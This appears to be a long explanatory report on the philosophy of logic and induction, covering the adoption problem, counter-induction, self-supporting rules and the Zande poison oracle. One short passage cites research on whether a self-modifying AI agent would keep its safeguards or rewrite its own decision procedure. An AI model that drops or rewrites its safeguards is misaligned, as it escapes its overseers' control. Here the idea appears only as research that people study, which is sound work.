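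People who resemble Ann in one part of their lives are common. A student wants to pass an exam, knows she has to revise, and doesn't open the book. But she has set her alarm to avoid missing the exam and sharpened her pencils to write with, so her friends can ask why she treats revision differently. They couldn't ask Ann a similar question, because she behaves the same way in every part of her life.

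Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Created Already In Motion* (2008), a blog post about the Tortoise that uses the invented word "fuzzle". A mind may believe that a toddler is on the train tracks and that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it will not move unless it also contains a process that turns whatever it labels "fuzzle" into action. Adding the belief that acting on fuzzle labels is itself fuzzle does not help. Even a proof that minds with the process are more fuzzle than minds without it would change only a mind that was already built to replace its own code with whatever code it judged more fuzzle.

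A reader objected that the Tortoise would now ask for a second process to tell the mind to run the first, and then a third. Another contributor answered that such processes perform actions rather than make statements. This is a good answer, because a written instruction needs somebody to carry it out, while a process in a mind, like the turning of the calculator's gears, is already the carrying out.

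### Can anyone take up a rule by accepting it?

The American logician Saul Kripke used the same gap to argue against the idea that people can choose a new logic as they choose a scientific theory. As Timothy Williamson summarises the objection, people who did not already have a logic could not work out what the new system implied. Kripke gave the argument in a 1974 lecture, later published as *The Question of Logic* (Kripke 2024). His immediate target was Hilary Putnam's 1968 proposal that physicists adopt a non-classical logic to deal with puzzles in quantum mechanics. Putnam's proposal built on Quine's view that the laws of logic are hypotheses that experience could lead us to revise.

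Kripke considers universal instantiation, the rule that leads from "all" to "each". For example, if all ravens are black, then this raven is black. Quine's picture suggests that a person who believes the first statement is committed to the second only if she also accepts a law that universal statements imply their instances. But that law is itself a universal statement, so if she can't get from "all ravens" to "this raven", she can't get from "all universal statements" to "this universal statement" either. Kripke says that the law, if treated as one more hypothesis, would not lead to a single prediction.

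Birman (2023), in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, develops the argument through a character called Harry. (She previously wrote as Romina Padró.) Harry has never inferred anything about a particular case from a universal statement. He believes that all the animals in a certain film talk, and that Alex is an animal in the film, but he doesn't conclude that Alex talks. We tell him that all universal statements imply each of their instances, and he believes us. To use this, he would have to reason as follows:

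All universal statements imply each of their instances. "All the animals in the film talk" is a universal statement, so it implies each of its instances.

This is another inference from "all" to "each", so he can't make it. Birman concludes that nobody can adopt certain basic principles of logic, where adopting a principle means starting to infer in accordance with it because one has accepted it. Only people who don't already infer that way would need to adopt the principle, and they are unable to.

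According to *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, a survey of the debate, philosophers still dispute exactly what the argument shows. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, think the original version depends on assumptions that are natural but resistible. One questionable assumption is that using a rule means inferring something from a statement of it. If that were true, nobody could use any rule, because each use would require a further inference, as it does for Achilles. If it is false, Harry's inability to infer anything from the statement doesn't yet prove that he can't come to follow the rule. Boghossian and Wright still think a different argument raises a real difficulty for a significant class of basic principles.

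Devitt and Roberts compare inferring to the Fosbury Flop, the backwards style of high jump. An athlete can read a description of the jump and still be unable to do it. She learns by following the instructions many times, until she no longer needs them. Harry can't train himself this way, because he has to know when to apply his instruction. The instruction would have to be roughly: "If I want to know about a particular thing, and I believe something about all things of its kind, infer that it is true of this one." To apply this to Alex, he would need to get from a general instruction to a particular case, and from an "if" to what follows it.

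Devitt and Roberts suggest that Harry hire a coach. The coach waits until Harry believes that all the animals in the film talk and that Alex is one of them, and wants to know about Alex. The coach then says, "Infer that Alex talks," and Harry obeys. After many such examples, he begins to draw these conclusions unprompted. Devitt and Roberts say that he has adopted the rule because he accepted the principle, since accepting it gave him his reason to hire the coach. They concede that Harry is very hard to imagine. He has to be sophisticated enough to understand a principle that people stated only recently, yet lack a habit of reasoning that our ancestors probably had millions of years ago.

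### Having part of a rule

Harry lacks the rule completely. Nava (2025) argues in *Adopting an Inference Rule* that someone who has part of a rule can acquire the rest by reasoning. Nava compares this person to a beginner at chess who has just heard how the knight moves. At first the beginner works out each move from the statement of the rule, using other rules of inference she already has. She is using the knight rule itself only when, with practice, she simply sees where the knight can go.

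The same process can extend modus ponens. Suppose a woman follows it except when the second half of an "if" statement contains another "if". She believes these two statements:

The bridge is open.
If the bridge is open, then if it is Friday, the market is busy.

She cannot go straight to "If it is Friday, the market is busy." She then accepts a general statement of modus ponens: for any two sentences, if the first is true and the "if" sentence from the first to the second is true, then the second is true. In her case, this means that if "The bridge is open" is true, and the long sentence about the bridge is true, then "If it is Friday, the market is busy" is true. The inner "if" now appears only inside the name of a sentence, so her limited version of modus ponens is enough. She concludes that the sentence about Friday is true, and so that if it is Friday, the market is busy. After doing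 this often enough, she can take the step directly.

Some competent reasoners reject modus ponens for sentences of this kind. In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee gave an example from the 1980 American presidential election. The polls put Ronald Reagan, a Republican, far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. Modus ponens leads from these beliefs to "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will." But if Reagan had lost, Carter would almost certainly have won.

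Other philosophers deny that McGee's case is a counterexample to modus ponens, and they can argue with him about it. Both sides use the rule for simpler sentences, and both appeal to what the polls made it reasonable to believe. If this is a disagreement about rationality, it is one of the easiest to have, even though it concerns the same rule that the Tortoise refused to apply.

Nava adds that there is no smallest part of modus ponens that a learner must have, because learners need only enough varied examples for the pattern to stick. But someone with no part of it still cannot adopt it. Cohnitz and Nicolai argue in *How to adopt a logic* (2021) that no significant revision of logic faces this problem. As Nava notes, most proposals ask people to restrict a rule they already follow, and nobody proposes dropping modus ponens altogether.

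So Harry's difficulty does little to stop logicians from changing their logic. It matters more for systems that start with no logic, and for what other people could do about such systems.

### Teaching, surgery and the alphabetical chooser

Yudkowsky said that the alphabetical chooser must first be reprogrammed, for example by getting it to adopt a theory with an earlier name, and that only then can anyone argue with it. Harry and his coach seem to offer a third possibility. The coach repeatedly tells Harry what to infer until he infers it himself, without operating on his brain or giving him reasons.

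Devitt and Roberts admit that most of this process is not rational. They also consider a version of Harry who accepts the principle and has a surgeon install the habit. They find this a less interesting solution because it involves no learning. Nava describes a similar case, in which a man takes a pill that changes his brain so that he can use a rule he lacked. Nava denies that the man has adopted the rule, because no statement of it guided him. The surgery, the pill and much of the coaching bypass the learner's weighing of reasons, so they count as reprogramming. But Harry has reasons for going to the coach, and he could weigh an argument that the surgeon would be quicker.

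The alphabetical chooser can't do this. Whether it hired the coach would depend only on the wording of its options, and even if it did hire her, nothing in its rule suggests that it would learn from repetition. Ann is in nearly as bad a position. She might believe that a coach would teach her to act on her desires, and even want to learn, but hiring the coach would be a means to an end. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for both of them, though for Harry it applies only to the last stage.

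One contributor to the discussion of *Created Already In Motion* doubts that there is a sharp line between telling a system something and physically setting it in motion. A spoken sentence is also a physical cause, and a programmable mind can acquire a new process from weak signals. Even a rock could acquire one if somebody first built a machine out of it. This is a fair point about physics, but Harry still differs from a rock that has yet to be made into a machine, because he would cancel the coach if he learned that she was a fraud.

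### Arguments that would convince every mind

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky generalises from cases like these and claims that for any argument, however good, there could be a mind that rejects it. He first argues that a claim about every mind that a trillion bits could specify has two to the power of a trillion chances to be false. On its own this proves little, because a claim can have infinitely many chances to be false and still be true. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers, and none of them is odd.

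Yudkowsky's physical argument is better. Suppose a mind accepts an argument, and at that moment one of its transistors outputs +3 volts. We could build an almost identical system in which a little grey man under that transistor climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts. If the argument had to convince every mind, something would have to stop him. Yudkowsky imagines a little blue woman, whom nobody built into the system, appearing from nowhere to strangle him. No argument can make her appear, so whether an argument compels agreement depends on the mind that processes it.

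The grey man shows that no argument can guarantee a particular output, but it is less clear that his system rejects the argument. If the rest of the system plans as though the conclusion were true, it resembles someone who is convinced but has a tic that makes her shake her head. If the −3 volts also changes its plans, the system doesn't accept the conclusion, but it still may not have found anything wrong with the argument. Like the notebook, it doesn't agree, but it has no rival view either.

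Yudkowsky thinks that people who hope for a universal argument imagine a reasonable ghost inside every machine, which would look over the code and overrule it if it was mistaken. He says that removing every assumption and habit of inference from a mind would leave us with a rock rather than a perfectly open-minded philosopher.

The same problem arises outside ethics. A system without modus ponens will not accept any proof in geometry, and a system that never changes its beliefs in response to evidence will not accept any result in physics. Nobody takes this as a reason to doubt geometry or physics. So people who conclude that morality is only opinion, because some possible mind would reject every moral argument, should conclude the same about mathematics. This shows that one argument against objective morality, or objective rationality, is bad, but it does not show that either exists. It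 would be more troubling if beings who agreed with us about geometry and physics could find no fault in their own reasoning and still rejected our standard for making choices.

A common reply is that "universally compelling" only ever meant convincing to every mind that reasons, so it doesn't matter if an argument fails to convince rocks, pocket calculators or lunatics. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how we decide which minds reason.

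If a mind counts as a reasoner only when good arguments convince it, then the claim that good arguments convince every reasoner is true by definition. It assumes the distinction between reasoners and other minds that it was supposed to establish. A salesman could use the same method to prove that every intelligent person wants his encyclopaedia, by calling anyone who doesn't want it unintelligent.

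We might instead count a mind as a reasoner if it manages to get what it wants in a fairly complicated world. A creature that wants to live, believes that a berry would kill it and therefore eats the berry will soon die. We can apply this test without asking who accepts Euclid, but it draws the boundary in the wrong place. The alphabetical chooser would survive for years if someone gave the safe options names that came early in the alphabet. And a system that reasoned well about berries, bridges and money could have a grey man who appeared only when it read one particular theorem. It would live successfully without ever accepting the theorem. Success in the world may require some habit of drawing conclusions, but it doesn't require accepting the conclusion of every good argument.

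A third possibility is to require only that a mind follow some rules of inference. That excludes the rock and the notebook without deciding in advance which arguments a reasoner must accept. It also leaves room for an objection from another reader of *Created Already In Motion*, who points out that having to start somewhere doesn't mean we started in the right place. If a mind had different starting rules, each of us would judge the other by our own. How much we could say to each other would depend on how much our rules overlapped.

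### Aristotle and the man who says nothing

In Book IV, chapter 4 of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle responds to an opponent who rejects a starting point of reasoning, the principle of non-contradiction. Under this principle, the same thing cannot both have and lack the same attribute at the same time and in the same respect. He thinks demanding a proof of it shows poor education, because proving everything would require an endless series of proofs. Any proof of the principle would also rely on it, and so would assume what the opponent denies.

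But Aristotle thinks we can refute the opponent if he will say something. He need only utter a word that means something to himself and to someone else. Aristotle doesn't ask him to assert that anything is or is not the case, because the opponent might call that begging the question. If he says "man" and means a two-footed animal, he picks out one thing and excludes others. If "man" applied just as well to whatever is not a man, he would have conveyed nothing. So he relies on the principle he denies when he speaks. If he won't speak, Aristotle says, he is no better than a plant, and it is absurd to look for an argument against him.

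Aristotle does better than Achilles because he starts from something his opponent is already doing, instead of asking him to accept another premise. His argument is much less effective against someone who denies the principle only in special cases. The philosopher Graham Priest, for example, thinks that a few contradictions are true, such as those that arise from the sentence "This sentence is false", but he can use the word "man" with as definite a meaning as anyone else. Like McGee, he still accepts plenty that others can use as premises when arguing with him.

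Even if a man who denies the principle of non-contradiction in every case says nothing, his actions can still count against him. Aristotle asks why he walks to Megara when he thinks he ought to go there, and why he doesn't walk into a well if he thinks that falling in is both good and not good. Avoiding the well is evidence that he thinks it better not to fall in. If the alphabetical chooser avoided the well, that would be evidence only of how somebody had worded its options.

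## Reasoners who expect the opposite of what experience shows

Most people keep away from wells because others have been hurt falling into them. A counter-inductor thinks an event is less likely the more often it has happened, so each injury makes the next fall look safer to her. Unlike the Tortoise, who won't draw conclusions, and the alphabetical chooser, who makes no predictions, she does both, but her predictions are the reverse of ours.

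### Ten sunrises

Suppose Ruth and a counter-inductor called Nora have watched the sun rise on ten mornings out of ten, and know nothing else about it. Ruth uses a rule that comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It suits someone who thinks that every morning has the same chance of a sunrise but has no idea what that chance is. Nora uses its mirror image. If the sun has risen on *s* of *n* mornings, the two rules give the next sunrise these probabilities:

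Laplace's rule: (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) = 11/12
Nora's rule: (*n* − *s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) = 1/12

A bag that starts with one white ball and one black can model the chances under either Laplace's rule or Nora's. Each morning someone draws a ball, which is white if the sun rises, and puts it back with a new one. Under Laplace's rule, the new ball always matches the one drawn, so after ten white draws the bag holds eleven white balls and one black. Under Nora's rule, the new ball is always the other colour, so after the same ten draws the bag holds one white ball and eleven black.

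Expecting less of what one has already seen can be sensible. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky imagines drawing three red balls and six white ones from an urn. Laplace's rule gives the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. But if the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11. Each red ball drawn then makes another less likely. Ruth would reason the same way if she believed this about the urn. Nora expects the opposite of the record whatever she is forecasting, whether or not she thinks anything is running out.

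### Two rules that support themselves

Under Nora's rule, the sun had an even chance of rising on the first morning, and she happened to bet against it. She has now been wrong ten times out of ten. Ruth suggests that this record is a reason to change the rule. Nora applies the rule to the record itself and finds that, after no successes in ten attempts, her next forecast has an 11/12 chance of being right. Yudkowsky imagines beings who think like this and who, when asked why they keep using methods that never work, reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

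Ruth defends her rule by pointing out that it has been right ten times out of ten, so by Laplace's rule it has an 11/12 chance of being right tomorrow. This defence is much more familiar than Nora's, but it has the same structure.

The difficulty goes back to Hume, who asked what justifies any inference from things we have observed to things we haven't. A deductive proof can't justify it, because the conclusion goes beyond the premises, and an inductive argument would rely on the kind of inference in question. In the 1950s the philosopher Max Black argued that an inductive rule can support itself without circularity. His example was the rule that if most observed cases have had some feature, the next case probably will too. If most uses of this rule have succeeded, the rule implies that its next use probably will as well. Black pointed out that this conclusion is not among the premises. He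 also argued that a run of failures would count against the rule, so a run of successes must count in its favour.

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, replied with a counter-inductor's version of Black's argument in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (1957). The counter-inductor reasons that most uses of her rule have failed, so its next use will probably succeed. The same facts therefore support whichever rule a person already accepts, and someone trying to decide which rule is better would learn nothing from either argument. Even someone who had followed Black's rule until now might take its long success as a sign that it was "running out of luck".

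In *The Problem of Induction*, Salmon accepts that Black's argument doesn't assume its conclusion as a premise. He says that it is circular in another way, because we have to trust the rule before its record can count as evidence for it. He calls this rule-circularity, and shows how little it proves with a deductive example:

If affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black.
Coal is black.
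So affirming the consequent is valid.

Affirming the consequent is the mistake of inferring "P" from "If P, then Q" and "Q". Both premises here are true, but the argument relies on affirming the consequent to conclude that affirming the consequent is not a mistake.

Black thought that a rule we already had some reason to trust could gain or lose support from its record, and that we have independent grounds for rejecting counter-induction. He did not claim to have answered Hume. His account reasonably describes how a meteorologist checks her methods, but it doesn't help with someone who disputes the starting point. Arranging the rules in levels, so that an argument at one level supports the rule below it, doesn't help either. *The Problem of Induction*, a set of course notes from the University of Lisbon, describes Brian Skyrms's objection that a counter-inductor can support her own rules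 in the same way. She argues that her forecasts about the sun will succeed because they have failed so far. If her forecasts about those forecasts have failed too, she counts that as further support.

The one difference between Ruth's position and Nora's is the track record each needs to trust her own rule. Suppose the sun stays down on the eleventh morning. Nora has her first success, and by her own rule the chance that her next forecast will be right falls from 11/12 to 11/13. If she went on to be right more often than wrong, her rule would give her next forecast less than an even chance of being right. Nora can therefore trust her rule only while it is failing, whereas Ruth needs hers to be succeeding. Ruth will think this difference settles their disagreement, but only because she takes past failure as a sign of more failure to come.

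### What self-approval can rule out

If Nora's rule supports its own use, we might wonder why it matters whether a rule does this. David Lewis gives a good answer in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). We need some method to estimate anything, including how accurate methods are. He compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where a reader must know which one to trust to find out which one to trust. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate.

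An immodest method, one that rates no rival above itself, isn't necessarily a good one. Lewis cites a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". But a method that isn't immodest has a serious fault. If a magazine rates a competitor above itself, a reader who trusts it should cancel her subscription. Similarly, someone who trusts a method that recommends a rival should switch to the rival, so she can't go on trusting the original method.

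Nora's rule passes this test easily. One common measure of a forecast's inaccuracy is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a sunrise as 1 and its absence as 0. Nora thinks the sun has a 1/12 chance of rising tomorrow, so she expects the following errors:

Her own forecast of 1/12: 1/12 × (11/12)² + 11/12 × (1/12)² ≈ 0.08
Ruth's forecast of 11/12: 1/12 × (1/12)² + 11/12 × (11/12)² ≈ 0.77

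Ruth gets the same two figures the other way round. Each expects to be about ten times as accurate as the other.

Lewis hoped for a while that immodesty might pick out a single method. He applied it to a family of rules that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. These rules add some imaginary observations to the real ones, divided equally among the possible results. Laplace's rule for sunrises adds two imaginary mornings, one with a sunrise and one without. Lewis calculated that on any given evidence exactly one rule in the family is immodest. After ten sunrises in ten mornings, it is the rule that adds no imaginary mornings, which makes the next sunrise certain, as it would have after just one. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable and blamed his measure of accuracy. Critics soon objected that the measure included errors in cases that the evidence had already ruled out, and that without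 those errors every rule in the family is immodest. If they are right, the test doesn't help us choose among these rules.

The same reasoning applies to decision procedures, which can have the defect Lewis found in the magazine. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) studies when an agent that could change its own decision procedure would leave it alone, partly to learn whether an AI system would keep its safeguards. It calls a decision theory that recommends switching to another "in some sense inconsistent", and gives causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem as an example.

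Even this conclusion depends on Demski and colleagues' assumption that the agent's world is fair in roughly Yudkowsky's sense, since in an unfair world agents could be penalized simply for staying the same. Under this assumption, they prove that certain agents never strictly prefer to rewrite themselves. These agents act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act beforehand.

For agents that decide one case at a time, the proofs also require a good deal of self-trust. One proof must assume that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption described as "bold and unjustifiable". A later proof replaces this with an assumption likened to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An agent that trusts itself this much will keep its procedure, but its trust might be misplaced.

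A lack of reflective consistency can therefore rule out a procedure, at least in a fair environment, but being reflectively consistent doesn't show that a procedure is rational. Nora would keep her rule if someone offered her Ruth's, and even the alphabetical rule selects itself when its name comes first. Yudkowsky says much the same about himself: "The point is not to be reflectively consistent. The point is to win." Nora could share that goal and still keep her rule, because she expects to start winning tomorrow.

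He also defends his own way of reasoning with an example. Suppose somebody writes on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The first claim supports the second, but we can't tell any plausible story about how the mass of helium could have affected what the person wrote. We can tell such a story about our brains, because natural selection would have eliminated creatures that learned the wrong lesson from experience. He admits that he is using his brain to judge his brain, and asks what else he could use. This seems right as advice. It also shows how he differs from the person who wrote the sheet, since he is ready to find that his brain is unreliable. But the story about natural selection rests on inductive evidence, so Nora could accept that counter-inductors have always died out and conclude that they are very likely to do well in future.

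### Whether Nora disagrees with Ruth

Nora says that the sun probably won't rise tomorrow, and Ruth says that it probably will. Nobody could coherently hold both beliefs, so Nora and Ruth disagree in belief. Ruth never had that kind of disagreement with the alphabetical chooser. One of the two forecasts will turn out to be worse tomorrow morning.

Ruth and Nora move further apart as they see more evidence, whereas two people who disagree about such a thing can ordinarily expect it to bring them closer together. After ten sunrises, Ruth gives the next one a probability of 11/12 and Nora gives it 1/12. After a hundred, they give it 101/102 and 1/102. Ruth could get the forecast she wants from Nora by telling her about a town in the far north where the sun stayed down for sixty mornings in midwinter. With ten sunrises in seventy mornings, Nora's rule gives the next one a 61/72 chance. Nora would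 be weighing the report as a reason, so this isn't reprogramming, but Ruth herself thinks the report counts against a sunrise.

Whether they also disagree about rationality depends on why Nora reverses the record. She may simply be sure that the world works like the second bag, in which every white draw adds a black ball. Then she weighs evidence as Ruth does and has an odd belief about the sun. A small doubt would be enough to cure her. Suppose she had given the first bag one chance in a million of being the right picture:

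Ten white draws from the first bag: 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11
Ten white draws from the second bag: 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/11 = 1/39,916,800

Ten sunrises are 3,628,800 times as likely if the first bag is the right picture. After seeing them, she would think the first bag 78 per cent likely to be right and would expect the sun to rise. To remain a counter-inductor, this Nora has to give the first bag a probability of zero.

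Nora might instead reverse the evidence about the bags as well, and trust a picture less the better it has predicted. She and Ruth would then disagree about what counts as evidence for what, which Salmon thinks is the real subject of the problem of induction. If a die has shown a two on a sixth of its throws, then under one rule this is evidence that it will continue to do so, under another it is irrelevant, and under a counter-inductive rule it is evidence against. This Nora does seem to disagree with Ruth about rationality, because both want accurate forecasts and each thinks the other is pursuing them in the wrong way.

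Ruth can still try deductive arguments, because Nora accepts deduction. Salmon points out that if the proportion of sunrises settles down in the long run, estimates based on the observed proportion will get as close to it as anyone likes, while a persistent counter-inductor's estimates will stay wrong unless the proportion is exactly one half. If the sun rises on 90 per cent of mornings, Ruth's estimate approaches 0.9 and Nora's approaches 0.1. Nora can check the proof and accept it. But a bag that gains a black ball for every white draw, and a white ball for every black draw, evens out over time. Her rule therefore leads her to expect a proportion of one half, which is the only case where Salmon's proof does not show that her estimates will stay wrong.

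Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, tried to show that induction will work if any method does. If a crystal gazer were right year after year, an inductor would notice and start relying on her. Nora can't make the same argument for her own method, because the more often a crystal gazer was right, the less Nora would trust her. But she can say that she doesn't expect any method to keep working. Salmon considers Reichenbach's approach the most promising available, but concedes that a precise version of the argument justifies too many rules equally well.

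A better argument might start from Nora's notebook. She defends her rule by saying that it has failed ten times, and she knows this from notes that have been accurate whenever she has checked them. Her rule implies that they are probably inaccurate now, so she loses the premise she needs. Ruth doesn't have this problem, since her rule implies that accurate notes will probably stay accurate. So the parallel between the two self-supporting arguments holds only if Nora exempts her notes and her memory from her rule. She can do that, but then she relies on past success in some matters and not in others, and Ruth can ask why she doesn't rely on it for sunrises.

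### Entitlement without a justification

Nora may have no answer and still keep her rule. Ruth might then wonder whether she is entitled to her own rule, since she can't justify it to Nora and can't justify it to herself without using it.

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson thought the question confused, because "being reasonable" means proportioning belief to inductive evidence. Salmon answers that this lets people who use induction call themselves reasonable but doesn't show that their methods are any good at finding the truth. Nora could agree never to call herself reasonable, just as the Namers could give up the word "rational", and still make the same forecasts.

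Other philosophers hold that people may rely on some rules without any evidence for them, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* describes as default reasonableness or entitlement. They differ over what gives people this entitlement. Paul Boghossian, in his half of *Blind Reasoning*, a two-part paper with Timothy Williamson, argues that the most basic deductive reasoning is "blind but blameless". He suggests that the meanings of logical words may help to explain why. If nobody can think an "if" thought without being disposed to use modus ponens, then people can hardly be at fault for using it before they have justified it. On this account, something about the rule entitles us to use it. Boghossian later wrote, in *What is inference?* (2012), that a correct understanding of inference threatens to undermine this explanation.

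According to Janvid, in *Empirical Indefeasibility and Nonfactuality*, Hartry Field holds that no experience could count against certain rules, and that their reasonableness does not depend on any factual property. On this view, someone who calls a rule reasonable is evaluating it, much as Ruth does when she recommends a way of choosing.

Boghossian's explanation works best for deduction. Harry, who could infer nothing from an "all" statement, may not have understood "all". But Nora understands "sun", "tomorrow" and "more often", and it is hard to name a concept she must lack to reason as she does. Field's account extends more easily to her case because it doesn't require her to have misunderstood anything. On his account, Ruth can sincerely call Nora's rule unreasonable, but Nora can say the same of Ruth's, and no further fact makes one of them right about what is reasonable. Salmon feared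 this result, and thought that if nobody could justify induction, our beliefs about the world would be a matter of convention.

That fear seems exaggerated. Whether the sun comes up will still be a matter of fact, even if no fact settles which rule is reasonable, and Ruth's forecast doesn't become a convention just because she can't defend her rule to everyone. If Boghossian's or Field's approach can cover induction, she is entitled to act on her forecast without first convincing Nora.

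## People who decide by a poison oracle

Nora and the alphabetical chooser are invented, but real societies have made important decisions in ways outsiders find nearly as strange. In the late 1920s the Azande, a people of central Africa, settled accusations of witchcraft and adultery by giving poison to chickens. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them and described the practice in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), and philosophers have argued about it ever since.

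### Two chickens for each question

The poison, called *benge*, was a red powder made from a forest creeper. An operator mixed it with water and squeezed the liquid into a chicken's beak while a questioner sat nearby and addressed the poison. They did this away from people's homes to keep it secret and to avoid pollution and witchcraft, according to the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, a record of one of Evans-Pritchard's photographs. The chicken usually had convulsions, then died or recovered. Eva Gillies writes in her introduction to the abridged edition of Evans-Pritchard's book that a chemical analysis found the powder similar to strychnine.

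The questioner told the poison what each result would mean. If a husband suspected a man of sleeping with his wife, he might ask it to kill the chicken if the man was guilty and to spare it if he was innocent. He then gave poison to a second chicken with the outcomes reversed. If the first had died, he asked the poison to spare the second if its verdict was true. The pair of results had four possible meanings:

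| First chicken | Second chicken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| dies | survives | guilty |
| survives | dies | innocent |
| dies | dies | none |
| survives | survives | none |

This is a better check than it may look. Suppose the questions have no effect on the poison, and a strong batch kills 70 per cent of chickens. With only one chicken, the oracle would find 70 per cent of suspects guilty. With two, the chances are:

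Dies, then survives: 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%
Survives, then dies: 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%
Both die: 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%
Both survive: 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

The second test removes the bias by making "guilty" and "innocent" equally likely, however strong the poison is, but a verdict is no more accurate than a coin toss. In 58 per cent of cases the two tests contradict each other and there is no verdict, which would never happen with an oracle that always answered truthfully.

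The Azande noticed contradictions and had many explanations for them. Someone might have gathered the wrong plant or broken a taboo, the poison might be too old, or witchcraft or angry ghosts might have interfered. They could also test a suspect batch. Evans-Pritchard reports that a questioner might ask the poison to kill the chicken if he was going to spear the moon that day. If the chicken died, he knew the poison was bad.

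Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison for his own household and neighbours, and they followed its verdicts. He found this as satisfactory a way of running his affairs as any other he knew. This is understandable, because many household decisions are between options that seem about equally good, where a coin toss does no harm and may prevent a quarrel. His experience is much weaker evidence of how well the oracle identified adulterers.

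In the old Zande kingdoms, the poison oracle's verdicts had the force of law. Gillies says other evidence could play a part in adultery cases, but only the oracle was conclusive. *Spiders In and Out of Court*, a comparison of divination in two other African societies, notes that the Zande could refer a verdict to higher courts and finally to the king's oracle, which used the same technique as everyone else's.

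### What the Azande wanted from the oracle

A man who consulted the oracle about adultery wanted to know whether his wife had slept with someone, and he chose the oracle because he thought it would tell him. He would throw away any batch of poison he thought was bad. The alphabetical chooser is not trying to find anything out, and would keep using a bad batch if "bad batch" came first alphabetically. Renaming the suspect would change the chooser's verdict but would not affect the Azande's trust in the oracle.

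The Azande also had ordinary ideas of cause and effect. In Evans-Pritchard's best-known example, an old granary collapses on people sitting in its shade. The Azande know that termites have eaten the supports and that the people were there to escape the heat. They appeal to witchcraft to explain why the granary fell just when those people were under it. Europeans usually call this a coincidence and leave it unexplained.

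Ruth could therefore share the Azande's standard of rational choice. By her test of expected utility, someone who believes the oracle is nearly always right has good reason to ask it where to build his house. She disputes only the belief. But if she asks why he holds it, and he cites earlier verdicts that the king's oracle confirmed, they may disagree about what counts as evidence, as Ruth and Nora did.

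### How divination survives among people who want the truth

If people use an oracle because they think it works, we might expect them to discover that it doesn't. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, treat divination as an "epistemic technology", a tool for getting information, and use formal models to study why people might overestimate how well it works. The causes they identify are strong prior belief, underreporting of failures, and mistaken inferences about people's beliefs from their behavior.

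An example invented for this report shows how large these effects could be. Suppose an oracle is right in 60 of 120 consultations, and people talk about every success but only a quarter of the failures. Their neighbours then hear of 60 successes and 15 failures. A neighbour who takes these reports at face value will think the oracle is right 80 per cent of the time. Her arithmetic is correct, and she would trust the oracle less if someone told her about the other 45 failures.

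Prior belief can have a similar effect even if nobody hides anything. Suppose a woman was brought up to trust the oracle as much as if she had seen it succeed in 90 cases out of 100. She then watches 20 consultations, and the oracle gets 10 right. Her estimate of its success rate falls only from 90 per cent to 83 per cent, or 100 successes in 120. The change is in the right direction, but she would have to watch many more consultations before her estimate fell far.

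The third cause can operate even if nobody believes in the oracle. A man who doubts it may still consult it because doing so is little trouble or because his relatives insist. His neighbours see him at the consultation and conclude that he trusts the oracle, which makes them trust it more. They then consult it themselves, and he sees them do so.

People can also be suspicious of diviners without giving up on divination. In *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination*, an ethnographic study of a people in south-west China, Hong and Henrich describe clients who are sceptical and diviners who try to show that they are honest and open. They conclude that the Nuosu mainly regard divination as a way of getting information for decisions, and care a good deal about its accuracy. At least for the Nuosu, this counts against the view that divination is a ritual which outsiders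 mistake for an attempt to find something out. Unpredictability seems to have given the Azande a similar reason for trust. Gillies suggests that they took it as a guarantee of the verdict, much as we trust an experiment more if nobody could have known the result beforehand.

The research explains how reasonable people could come to trust an unreliable method. It doesn't follow that they are right to trust it, or that an outsider could show them they are wrong.

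### Winch's objection

Evans-Pritchard thought that the Azande reasoned well from premises that did not match reality. In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), the British philosopher Peter Winch objected to the claim about reality. He complained that Evans-Pritchard judged every practice by the scientific idea of agreement with reality. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, points out that this was more than a complaint about Evans-Pritchard's disbelief in witches. Winch thought that what counts as real, and how to check it, depends on the way of speaking and acting in which the question arises, so that a believer who asks whether God is real is not asking for the result of an experiment.

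Winch insisted that ideas must be checkable against something independent of them, so he did not think a claim was true just because a society accepted it. He warned that giving up this requirement would lead straight to relativism. The sociologist Wes Sharrock defends him against the charge that he was a relativist anyway.

Winch argued that the oracle's verdicts are the Azande's main way of deciding what to do, and that they don't treat them as hypotheses. A European who criticises the verdicts as failed hypotheses has therefore misunderstood them. Evans-Pritchard supplies some evidence for this. When he asked the Azande what would happen if someone gave a chicken the poison without putting a question to the oracle, they thought he was asking something silly. They said they didn't know, and that nobody would waste good poison to find out.

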